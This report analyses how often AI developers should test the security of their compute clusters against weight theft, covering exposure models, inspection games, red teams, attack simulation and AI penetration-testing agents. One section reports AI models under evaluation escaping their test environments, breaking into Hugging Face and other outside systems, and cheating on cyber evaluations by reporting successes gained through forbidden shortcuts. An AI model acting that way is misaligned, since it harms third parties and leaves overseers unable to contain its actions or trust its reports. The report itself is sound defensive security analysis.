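By most financial measures, developers have far more to lose than they did a year or two ago. Franzen reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it was worth $730 billion in February 2026, before new investment.

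A thief who copied the weights would not get all of that value, because a company's price also reflects its customers, staff and contracts for computing power. The cost of training is a better guide because it approximates what a thief would save. Developers rarely publish it, but Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which also covers serving customers, rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. By that measure, the target became about four times as valuable, compared with 14 times by revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

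Individual models, meanwhile, lose value as newer ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which gives a rough rate. If matching a model takes computing C at release, then *t* months later it takes about C × 2^(−t/8). Suppose the computing for a new model costs $1 billion. At constant prices, a rival with up-to-date methods could match it for about $350 million after one year, $125 million after two and $44 million after three. At the end of a three-year, nuclear-style test interval, stealing the original weights would therefore save a thief less than a twentieth of the original cost.

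The data behind the estimate end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. The estimate also assumes that the rival knows the latest methods, which are also secrets worth stealing. More recent commercial evidence is consistent with the estimate. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. That leaves less reason to run a stolen copy of the older model.

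A thief who gets into the cluster will take the newest model, so the site's value depends on that model even as last year's loses value. A stolen copy is worth most around the time of release, so testing the storage is more useful before training ends than a year later. Strategic value may last longer than commercial value, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a cheaper one comes out. A research method can improve many later models and keeps its value until rivals discover it or someone publishes it.

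### What changes slowly

Test results for one layer can stay valid while another layer changes rapidly. For example, the time an intruder needs to get from the gate to the racks depends on distances, doors and guard posts. If those stay the same, a three-year-old measurement may still be accurate, even if the cluster's code has changed.

Some technical defences are nearly as stable. A hardware root of trust is a component built into a machine that checks the first software to run at startup, so that later checks have a reliable starting point. Its design usually stays fixed for a whole generation of chips, so one thorough test can apply to thousands of identical machines, provided that their firmware matches. Standard configurations help in the same way. If administrators set up 1,000 new machines from a template that testers have already attacked, the cluster grows a great deal but gains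 few new weaknesses.

Vetting and the supply chain also change slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer should start planning buildings, personnel security programmes and supply-chain checks years before it needs them. The vetting rules may stay the same while thousands of new people pass through them, so a developer could test the process occasionally and keep checking that it can handle the volume. Approaching employees for secrets is not a new tactic either. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Lessons about how strangers get secrets out of researchers may remain useful long after the network has changed, though new staff still have to learn them.

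So part of the nuclear approach carries over. At the Kentucky campus, an exercise held after the last building opens could remain informative for years about the perimeter, the guard posts and the routes to the racks. It would go out of date sooner if the landlord replaced the guard force, or if Anthropic moved a model there that was valuable enough to attract a stronger attacker than the exercise simulated.

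## How quickly does a test result go out of date?

How long a clean test result stays true depends on how often new weaknesses appear. If a site gains one serious weakness every 30 years on average, a clean result has an even chance of still being true after about 21 years. For a cluster that gains one every six months, that period falls to about four months. Both rates are illustrative, because no AI developer has published a real one. A simple model using them can still give an idea of how much more often a fast-changing site needs testing and when extra tests stop helping.

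### The exposure share

Suppose serious weaknesses appear at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per month. Every T months, a perfect test finds all of them, and the owner repairs them immediately. The exposure share is the share of time when at least one serious, undiscovered weakness is present.

The site is clean just after a test. The chance that it is still clean *t* months later is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this chance over the whole interval gives the share of time that the site is clean, and the exposure share is the rest:

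exposure share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

λT is the expected number of new weaknesses per interval. When it is well below 1, the exposure share is close to λT/2, because the chance that a weakness arrives during the interval is about λT, and on average it arrives halfway through and is present for the remaining half.

Reliability engineers use the same approximation for safety devices that sit idle until an emergency, such as a shut-off valve. A jammed valve can go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes the formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for such devices. The fuller version in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the repair time to half the test interval. In the 1960s, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied the related problem of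 how to schedule inspections when only an inspection can reveal that a system has failed.

### A stable site and a changing cluster

With one weakness in 30 years and a test every 36 months, λT is 0.1 and the stable site is exposed about 5 percent of the time. The nuclear record suggests this rate of new weaknesses is not unreasonable. The Congressional Research Service counted eight successful mock attacks in 112 inspections. If each came from a different inspection and exposed a weakness that had appeared since the plant's previous inspection, a plant gained such a weakness about every 40 years. The true rate is probably higher, since mock attackers try only a few routes.

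The table gives the results for a cluster that gains a serious weakness every six months.

| Test interval | Share of time exposed | Exposure weighted by value | Chance that the cluster is still clean at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 83% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 57% | 61% | 14% |
| 3 months | 21% | 22% | 61% |
| 1 month | 8% | 8% | 85% |
| 18 days | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Testing the cluster once a year instead of every three years still leaves it exposed more than half the time. Switching from yearly to quarterly tests removes over 60 percent of that exposure. To match the stable site's 5 percent, the cluster needs a test about every 18 days.

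The weighted column weights each exposed day by the cluster's value to a thief, which is assumed to double every year. The weighted share is the integral of V(t) × (1 − e^(−λt)) over the interval, divided by the integral of V(t), where V(t) = 2^(t/12). Weighting raises the three-year figure because the cluster is most likely to have a weakness late in the interval, when there is most to steal. If value quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure recently did, the three-year figure would be 97 percent. Weighting makes little difference with monthly tests because value has little time to grow between them.

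Equal exposure may be the wrong goal, because tests cost money. If a test costs *c*, each exposed month costs *L*, and weaknesses arrive at a monthly rate λ, then testing every T months costs roughly c/T + LλT/2 per month. This is lowest when T = √(2c/(λL)), so weaknesses that arrive four times as often justify testing only twice as often. If the cheapest interval for the stable site were three years, the cheapest for the cluster at the same costs would be about six months, using the exact exposure formula because the approximation is too rough here. It would be about seven weeks if an exposed month cost ten times as much at the cluster.

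A regulator of AI developers would not know λ or L with any confidence. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when the chance of failure is unknown, but it still requires an estimate of what undetected failure costs.

### From exposure to theft

A site can be exposed without being robbed. HSE restricts its formula to devices needed no more than about once a year, and advises testing them often enough that a test will probably reveal a failure before the device is needed in an emergency. A cluster's customer-facing service, by contrast, faces attempted attacks all the time, so its risk depends on whether testers or attackers find a weakness first.

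The same formula gives the chance that attackers exploit a new weakness before a test finds it. If attackers take A months on average to find and use a weakness, with the same chance of succeeding each month, and a perfect test runs every T months, that chance is 1 − (1 − e^(−T/A))/(T/A). When A is three months, it is 75 percent with yearly tests and 15 percent with monthly ones. Better attack tools reduce A, so a schedule can become inadequate even if the cluster gains weaknesses no faster than before.

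Once attackers are inside, the deadline is much shorter. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on verifying agreements, defines a "critical time" as the longest delay in detection that still meets an agreement's aims. For stolen weights, the equivalent is the time needed to copy them, which is about 22 hours for one terabyte at 100 megabits per second. Full tests cannot run that often, so operators have to rely on monitoring to catch a theft in progress and use tests to find the weakness beforehand.

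### When tests miss things

Real tests miss weaknesses. Suppose that each test has a chance *p* of finding a given weakness, whatever happened in earlier tests. The weakness waits T/2 on average for the next test. Finding it takes 1/p tests on average, so it survives for another 1/p − 1 intervals. The mean time to discovery is:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A weekly test with a 20 percent chance of detection takes 4.5 weeks on average to find a weakness, while a yearly test with a 90 percent chance takes about 32 weeks. At the cluster's rate of one weakness every six months, the long-run exposure share is about 16 percent with the weekly test and 65 percent with the yearly one, so on these numbers the weekly test is much better despite its lower chance of detection.

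But this comparison assumes that every run has a fresh chance of success. Software that repeats the same checks on an unchanged system will usually give the same answer, so a 20 percent detection rate might mean that the tool finds the same fifth of weaknesses every time. Ten independent runs would find 89 percent of the weaknesses present at the start, whereas ten runs of this tool would find only the 20 percent found in the first run. It would never find the rest, however short the interval between runs.

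Adding a different method helps only if it finds what the existing one misses. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues showed in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) that the benefit of combining techniques depends on how effective each one is and on the dependence between them. Two scanners that look for the same known flaws may add little to each other, even if both score well separately.

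Physical safety tests can also miss hidden failures. Engineers often assume that a proof test reveals them all. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a chemical process to test its safeguards can be impractical or dangerous. A developer has similar reasons not to let testers crash a live cluster during a training run.

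### Two schedules

HSE's valve example shows the limits of a frequent test that covers only some kinds of failure. The valve fails at a rate of 0.016 a year. It can be fully tested only when the plant shuts down every four years, so the average probability that it will not work when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this probability to 0.015. The partial test finds sticking and one other kind of failure, which together account for 0.009 of the yearly rate. Running it every hour would barely reduce the probability further, because the failures it cannot detect contribute 0.014.

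Security tests can be divided in a similar way, by the kind of weakness they find. A weakness is shallow here if software can recognise it, such as a server without a known patch, and deep if finding it takes skilled people, such as a set of individually harmless permissions that together give access to the weights. If three-quarters of the cluster's weaknesses are shallow, a new shallow one arrives every eight months and a new deep one every two years. This example also assumes that each test finds every weakness of the kind it looks for.

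| Tests for shallow weaknesses | Tests for deep weaknesses | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Yearly | 57% |
| Weekly | Every three years | 49% |
| Weekly | Yearly | 22% |
| Daily | Yearly | 21% |
| Weekly | Every six months | 13% |

Weekly software tests are a big improvement on yearly ones, but daily tests add only about one percentage point more. Once software tests are weekly, running deep tests more often helps far more than running software tests more often. A developer therefore needs a separate schedule for each, and a single figure for how often it tests is a poor measure of its exposure. If 99 percent of its tests are automated, the average interval between tests will be short even if nobody has searched for deep weaknesses in three years.

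The deep tests need variety as well. A team that returns every year with the same habits may keep overlooking the same route, so the table's assumption that deep tests are perfect is optimistic. Timing also matters. If most deep weaknesses arrive in a burst with a network redesign, a test a week later will find them much sooner than one on a fixed date several months away.

### Predictable dates

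In the model so far, weaknesses arise by accident, regardless of when tests happen. But people can adapt to a test schedule. The owner can improve security for the test and relax afterwards, as some nuclear plants did in the 1990s. Attackers can wait for the test to finish.

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure how US nursing homes' effort changed between inspections. The inspections are unannounced, but 74 percent come 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. The homes made less effort when an inspection was unlikely and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die in the low-effort periods, and changes in the mix of patients did not explain the pattern.

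The researchers then simulated other schedules. Making the timing unpredictable, without adding inspections, would increase the number of lives that inspections save by 10 percent. Patients in the homes would benefit as much from 10 percent more inspections on the current pattern. But some gaps between inspections would be longer, so the regulator would have 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. Inspecting on fixed dates would save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the current pattern and improve the regulator's information by less than 1 percent.

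An AI developer may respond less to inspection than a nursing home does, because the threat of theft gives it a reason to maintain security between inspections, but the effect probably runs in the same direction. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds in a theoretical model that random inspections are best when effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs. Security work mostly aims to prevent breakdowns, which suggests that random inspections suit it better.

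### What random timing gains

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with few inspections and someone who would like to break the rules. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental control. In the original version, from Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods.

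Suppose a site faces one inspection over two periods. It gains 1 if it cuts corners unseen and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If it knows the inspection date, it can cut corners in the other period and gain 1 for certain. If it doesn't, the inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. Cutting corners in the first period then goes unseen with probability 2/3 and is caught with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting is no better, because the second period is safe only if the inspection has already happened, which also has probability 1/3. Random timing therefore reduces the site's gain by two-thirds without adding an inspection.

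von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved the general case. With four inspections in 12 months, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.42 for one attempt at cutting corners. The inspector visits in the first month with probability 29 percent, slightly less than the 33 percent that an even spread would imply, because holding inspections back keeps the threat alive. If the inspector publicly commits to the random rule, the site has no reason to break the rules while inspections remain, but it can do so freely after the last one. A regulator should therefore avoid a fixed quota that a developer can count down. Von Stengel suggests setting an overall frequency and using a public randomising device instead.

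Other inspection games model how long a violation goes undetected. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant with a full check at the end of each year and one inspection in between. If the operator knows the date of the extra inspection, the worst-case delay before detection is at least six months. With the best random timing, the expected delay is at most about 4.4 months.

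Random timing helps less when inspections can miss violations, a case Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) model in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. If the extra inspection misses half of the violations and raises no false alarms, their formula gives an expected delay of 7.3 months with random timing and eight months with the best fixed date. Random timing then shortens the delay by about 9 percent, compared with 26 percent when the inspection is perfect.

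Attackers who wait until a test is over pose a slightly different problem. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a defender and an attacker who can each secretly take control of a resource, such as a password or a server. The defender moves by, for example, changing the password or reinstalling the server. Moving at fixed intervals from a random starting point works best against an attacker who learns nothing during the game. It works badly against one who can find out when the defender last moved, because that attacker can strike just afterwards and keep control for most of the interval.

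The remedy is to draw the gaps between tests from an exponential distribution, so that a test is equally likely at every moment and knowing when the last one happened doesn't help predict the next. In the exposure model, tests at exponential gaps averaging three months would leave the cluster exposed 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for tests exactly three months apart. The short gaps reduce exposure only a little, while the occasional long gap allows weaknesses to build up.

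Picking a random day in each quarter is a cheaper compromise and gives an exposure share of 24 percent. But an attacker who notices a test on 5 January knows there will be no other until April. Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender did better by waiting a fixed time and then a random time than by using purely exponential gaps. A developer could also add a few surprise tests to a regular schedule. This is easy for automated tests and feasible for a red team, but harder for an exercise that needs a second guard force.

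### What nobody has measured

No AI developer has published its λ, the rate at which serious weaknesses arrive. Figures on how fast code, staff and hardware change are a poor substitute, because most changes do no harm and one bad permission can expose everything. The split between shallow and deep weaknesses is also unknown, as are the detection rates of different tests on AI clusters, the overlap between what they miss, and the time capable attackers need to find a new weakness. No one has measured whether developers relax after a test or whether attackers wait until a test is over.

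Developers could measure some of these themselves. Planting harmless weaknesses and counting how many the testers find would give an estimate of *p*, at least for weaknesses of that kind. Developers could also estimate the total number of weaknesses by having two teams test separately. If one team finds ten, the other finds eight and four are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. If both teams tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

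The rate at which new flaws appear is easiest to measure for code, because version records can show when someone introduced a flaw that testers found months later. Changes to guard routines and informal access arrangements rarely leave such a record.

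## What do standing red teams and automated attack simulation find, and what do they miss?

Standing red teams find deep weaknesses that short tests miss, and attack simulation quickly shows when a known defence has stopped working. AI agents can now find and combine flaws that nobody had noticed, often for less than $200 a run. None of these methods is much use against tampered hardware or an employee who sells secrets. AI agents are also a hazard, because some have broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations.

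### How a standing red team works

The US military has published the fullest account of a red team that works all year. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, has assessed the cyber defences of military commands during exercises since 2003. In 2013 it agreed with US Pacific Command that one assessment a year was not enough. DOT&E then set up what it calls a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, which works roughly like this:

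1. The owner of a network signs standing ground rules that allow attacks all year, so the team does not need a new agreement for each test. Leaders of three commands approved the first such rules in fiscal 2014, according to DOT&E.
2. Planners choose targets from intelligence about real attackers and assign each team a part of the network.
3. The team studies the network quietly, finds a way in, gains more powerful permissions and moves between systems until it could cause damage at a time of its choosing.
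4. It hands its access to the red team in a scheduled exercise, which then starts with an attacker already inside.
5. The owner fixes the weaknesses, and the testers check that the fixes work.

Time makes the biggest difference. The military's ordinary cyber exercises and tests last one or two weeks, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, an account of its work in 2023. A team with two weeks has to take the quickest route and risk being detected. At an AI cluster, a team with six months could spend the first month learning how repair technicians log in, then wait for a network upgrade before attempting an attack.

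### What the year-round teams found

DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2016 report that the persistent force had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, and it favours persistent testing, but it is not a controlled experiment. DOT&E was judging a programme it had designed, and it published no counts because the details are classified. The persistent teams also had help from specialists in advanced attacks, so their success may be partly due to skill rather than time.

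According to the same report, even red teams imitating attackers of moderate or lower capability routinely entered military networks and stayed undetected for long periods. They often used stolen passwords and software already on the network, so defenders could not tell their activity from normal work. Most of the systems DOT&E assessed met the main security requirements on paper, but red teams still broke into them.

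By 2023 the outer defences had improved and were effective at most commands, and defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its goal. Red teams that got inside generally reached their goals. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that red teams now find it harder to gain and keep access.

A red team may succeed less often because the defences are stronger or because the team itself is weaker. DOT&E has complained for a decade that its red teams are short of people. In 2016 it reported that private companies had hired away many of the best, and that those who remained were too busy to train and had fallen behind the methods of advanced attackers. In 2023 it said that replacing the experienced people lost in recent years would take many years. A developer whose red team succeeds less often should therefore check that the team has kept up before concluding that the cluster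 is safer, for example by occasionally bringing in an outside team and comparing results.

The shortage also limits year-round testing. One persistent mission in 2023 lasted about six months and occupied three red teams. In 2025 only six of DOT&E's 72 assessments were persistent campaigns. DOT&E argues that persistent campaigns still make good use of scarce people, because a team can use its access to one command's network to support exercises at several others. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing and threat assessment for military systems more generally.

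Red teams are also limited by what they have permission to attack. In 2023, DOT&E could not independently test the commercial clouds that hold classified military data, because the providers restricted access to their infrastructure. An AI developer that rents its cluster may have the same problem. Its red team can attack the developer's accounts and machines, but needs the provider's consent to attack the software that separates one customer from another.

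### How attack simulation works

Breach-and-attack simulation software uses a library of techniques that real attackers have used, usually organized by a public catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK. It runs a harmless version of each one. For example, it might drop a file that resembles malware but does nothing, or send dummy data between two machines it controls. It then searches the security systems' logs to see what they detected.

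The result for each technique shows whether the defences blocked it, logged it or raised an alert. Combining these into one score can mislead. Suppose the software tries 100 techniques and the defences block 70. Of the other 30, the monitoring system logs 20 and raises an alert for eight of those. A score of "70 percent protected" would hide the 22 techniques that succeeded without an alert, ten of which left no record for an investigator to find.

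After an automated attack simulation, staff fix what they can and run the same tests again. They can also repeat the tests after every system change. If an upgrade switches off logging on the storage machines, a nightly run will reveal it by the next morning. A yearly test would take six months on average to find it, assuming the testers checked those machines.

Independent evidence about attack simulation products is scarce. Most published figures come from vendors, who choose which techniques to simulate and use their own customers' results. These figures can show that defences often fail to raise an alert, but not that customers who run simulations suffer fewer break-ins.

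The closest independent evidence comes from human red teams doing similar work by hand. DOT&E runs cooperative "purple teaming" sessions, in which a red team attacks while defenders watch and fix problems almost immediately. It also stages attacks so that defenders can adjust their sensors. In 2025, Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E attributed to a cyber defence team on board and responses prepared in advance. Practice against known attacks therefore probably helps, although DOT&E had no comparison group and people choose their attacks more flexibly than software does.

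### Passing the simulation without stopping the attack

Automated attack simulation tests only the techniques in its library, so it cannot find a route that nobody has described before, and deep flaws remain even if it runs every night. Defenders can also learn to recognise the test. If every simulated theft sends a file with the same name, a rule that blocks that name will improve the score without stopping a real thief.

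Red teams have a version of this problem, because virus scanners start to detect their tools. In 2023 a working group sponsored by DOT&E supported development of a way to change the tools' recognisable features, so that a scanner could not stop a team just for using familiar software. A developer could do something similar in simulations by varying the harmless files and keeping some techniques secret from the staff who write the detection rules.

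Frequent simulation also adds to alert fatigue, where analysts receive so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. If a nightly run sets off 200 alerts, analysts have to investigate 200 false alarms or filter them out. A filter that hides everything from the test machine would also hide an attacker who took over that machine. It is safer to match alerts to the exact tests scheduled and send the rest to an analyst.

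### How AI agents search for weaknesses

An AI agent starts with a goal, such as reaching a dummy file in the weight storage, and a list of systems it is allowed to attack. It maps those systems, guesses where a weakness might be, tests that guess and reads the result. If the attempt gives it a password or a new permission, it uses that to look further. It may run many copies of itself, each following a different lead. A person has to confirm the findings, because agents report some weaknesses that don't exist.

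*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with ten hired professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates several agents. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82 percent of its reports were correct. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen. The existing agents mostly did worse than the professionals, so how the researchers organised the agents mattered a great deal.

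The study was small, with ten people and one network, and the models have improved since. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware.

| Irregular's difficulty rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

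Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which flaws an agent will find. Easy flaws may remain even after agents have tested a system. Neither model solved an elite challenge, so a developer may still need skilled people to look for the most difficult flaws. In another of Irregular's tests, which requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from failures on the way, the average success rate rose from 27 percent to 59 percent.

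### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 steps on average, the institute reported.

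The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute put the median cost at $168.

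Zero Energy provides much better evidence about testing than most ranges do because it lacked a planted route. The agents found weaknesses that the designers did not know they had left, as a developer would want a tester to do, rather than flaws the designers had hidden for them to find.

The task was also easier than a real theft. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows that agents can find routes through a hardened network once they are partly inside, but not that they could get in from the internet or avoid a security team. These limits hardly matter to a developer looking for flaws to fix, because the developer can give its own agent an employee's account and let it work undisturbed. But a regulator who wants to know whether the developer would catch a thief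 needs active defenders in the test.

A developer that had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, would have received a clean result despite the network's weaknesses. The institute tracks AI cyber capability by the length of task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. An AI agent's failure to break in a year ago is therefore poor evidence that a cluster is secure now, even if nothing in the cluster has changed.

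A test's results also depend on its budget. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. An agent that stops after spending $168 without finding anything may have needed more time, and a state agency would not stop at that amount.

### The price of frequent testing

At $168 a run, a weekly attack would cost about $8,700 a year and a daily one about $61,000. A real cluster is larger than Zero Energy and would cost more to search, but the computing would still be a small expense for a frontier developer. The best interval between tests is proportional to the square root of the cost per test, so a test that costs a hundredth as much justifies testing ten times as often.

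The total cost of a test falls less than the price of computing, because people still have to check the reports, fix the flaws and make sure the agent does no harm. Finding more flaws increases these costs.

Agents have one advantage over attack simulation, because they may try something different each time a developer repeats a test. But copies of one model probably miss some of the same weaknesses, so using several models from different developers would be better.

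Cheap agents also help attackers. If developers test monthly and attackers need three months on average to exploit a new weakness, attackers will exploit it before a test finds it 15 percent of the time. If cheap agents cut the attackers' average to one month, that figure rises to 37 percent, and developers have to test every ten days to bring it back to 15 percent. Developers may therefore spend much of what they save on cheaper tests on testing more often, just to keep risk at the same level.

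Developers keep some advantages. They can give an agent the source code, network plans and a valid account, none of which an outsider starts with. They also get the newest models first. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder points out that defenders can use this time to act before the same abilities become freely available without comparable safeguards. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so defenders now have less time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

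### Buildings, people and hardware

The table gives a rough judgement of which weaknesses at an AI cluster each method would find.

| Weakness | Standing red team | Attack simulation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm on the weight storage that fails after an upgrade | If the team happens to set it off | Yes, at the next run | Only if someone compares the attack with the alerts |
| Harmless permissions that together lead to the weights | Good chance, given months | No | Fair chance, and improving |
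| A side door that staff prop open | If the rules allow entry | No | No |
| A researcher willing to sell secrets | No, but the team can imitate one | No | No, but an agent can start with a researcher's account |
| A tampered component in a new rack | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |

Red teams can test a building's physical security if the owner lets them. In 2025 DOT&E sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to get into secure facilities. At several, they found physical weaknesses that gave them access to the networks inside. An AI developer could learn a lot from a similar mission at its city office, where a visitor who reached an unlocked computer could bypass many of the defences that attack simulation checks.

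Insiders are harder to test. A red team can start with an ordinary employee's permissions to learn how much damage a dishonest employee could do, but this doesn't show how many employees would take a bribe. Tampered hardware may also behave normally until its maker activates it, so an attack on the network would probably miss it. Finding it requires physically inspecting components and checking suppliers.

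### How much damage may a test do?

The most realistic attack on a live cluster might ruin a training run. Anthropic pays about $1.7 million an hour to rent capacity at the two Colossus clusters, so stopping all of it for an hour would waste about 10,000 times the median cost of one attack on Zero Energy. A developer deciding how often to run attack agents on a live cluster should worry much more about accidents than about the agents' computing bill.

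The military has been cautious for the same reason. In 2016 DOT&E complained that the people in charge of exercises and networks seldom allowed fully realistic attacks. In 2025 commands still avoided simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, though they allowed controlled effects with little impact. Red teams therefore often show that they could do damage without actually doing it, so these tests don't show whether the owner could recover.

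Testing on a copy avoids this problem. DOT&E says cyber ranges may be the only acceptable place for a red team to carry out a full attack as an advanced state would. It is paying for a virtual copy of some older nuclear command systems because the real ones lack the capacity to support operations and tests at once. For an AI developer, though, a copy goes out of date as quickly as the cluster changes. The developer could use the copy for attacks that might crash something, and run gentler tests on the live system to check that the two still match.

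### When the tester escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of some of its models with their safety limits loosened. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). In a later statement about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

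Nine days after OpenAI's confirmation, Anthropic reported that a review of its own evaluation runs had found three more cases in which models reached the open internet and interacted with outside systems. The AI Security Institute also said that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its later investigation examined why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.

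The companies were testing their models' capabilities, not a cluster's security, but an agent that tests a cluster needs the same skills and probably the same loosened limits. It also works on live systems, possibly without a closed test environment around it. If its task is to find a way to the model weights, a mistake could put real weights somewhere they should not be.

Written instructions are not enough to keep such an agent within limits. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an agent may report a success it achieved through a forbidden shortcut. Sinha and colleagues recommend formal rules of engagement for human red teams that test AI systems. With agents, a developer would also have to build the rules into the network, for example by blocking connections to anything outside the test, using accounts that expire and substituting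 dummy files for the weights. Someone independent of the agent should be able to stop it at any time.

The victims may not notice when these precautions fail. In two of Anthropic's three cases, the affected organisations had not detected the intrusion, and Anthropic found it only by going back through its records. A developer therefore needs to review complete logs of what its agents did, even when a test seems to have gone well.

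A developer that tests with AI agents should also check in advance that it has a model that will analyse what they did. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety systems could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Ondrejka tells the story to argue for giving defenders easier access to strong models, and his company has a commercial interest in that, but the check is still sensible.

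## What do bug bounties add, and can defenders keep up with the findings?

Bug bounties bring in outsiders who may notice flaws that a developer's own staff overlook, but mostly in systems that anyone can reach over the internet. They do little to test a cluster's internal network, and their rules usually forbid attacks on the cluster's staff and buildings. The larger problem in 2026 is that AI finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them, so extra testing can lengthen a developer's list of known weaknesses without making the cluster much safer.

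### How a bounty works

Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that handles such programmes for many organisations. Its May 2026 rules are fairly typical. They define the scope, which is what outsiders may attack and how, and offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. A developer can make that promise only for itself, so if it rents its cluster, the cluster's owner could still take legal action.

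A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report with a working demonstration. Staff then triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone else has already reported it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and makes a single payment for several flaws with the same cause. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing what they found.

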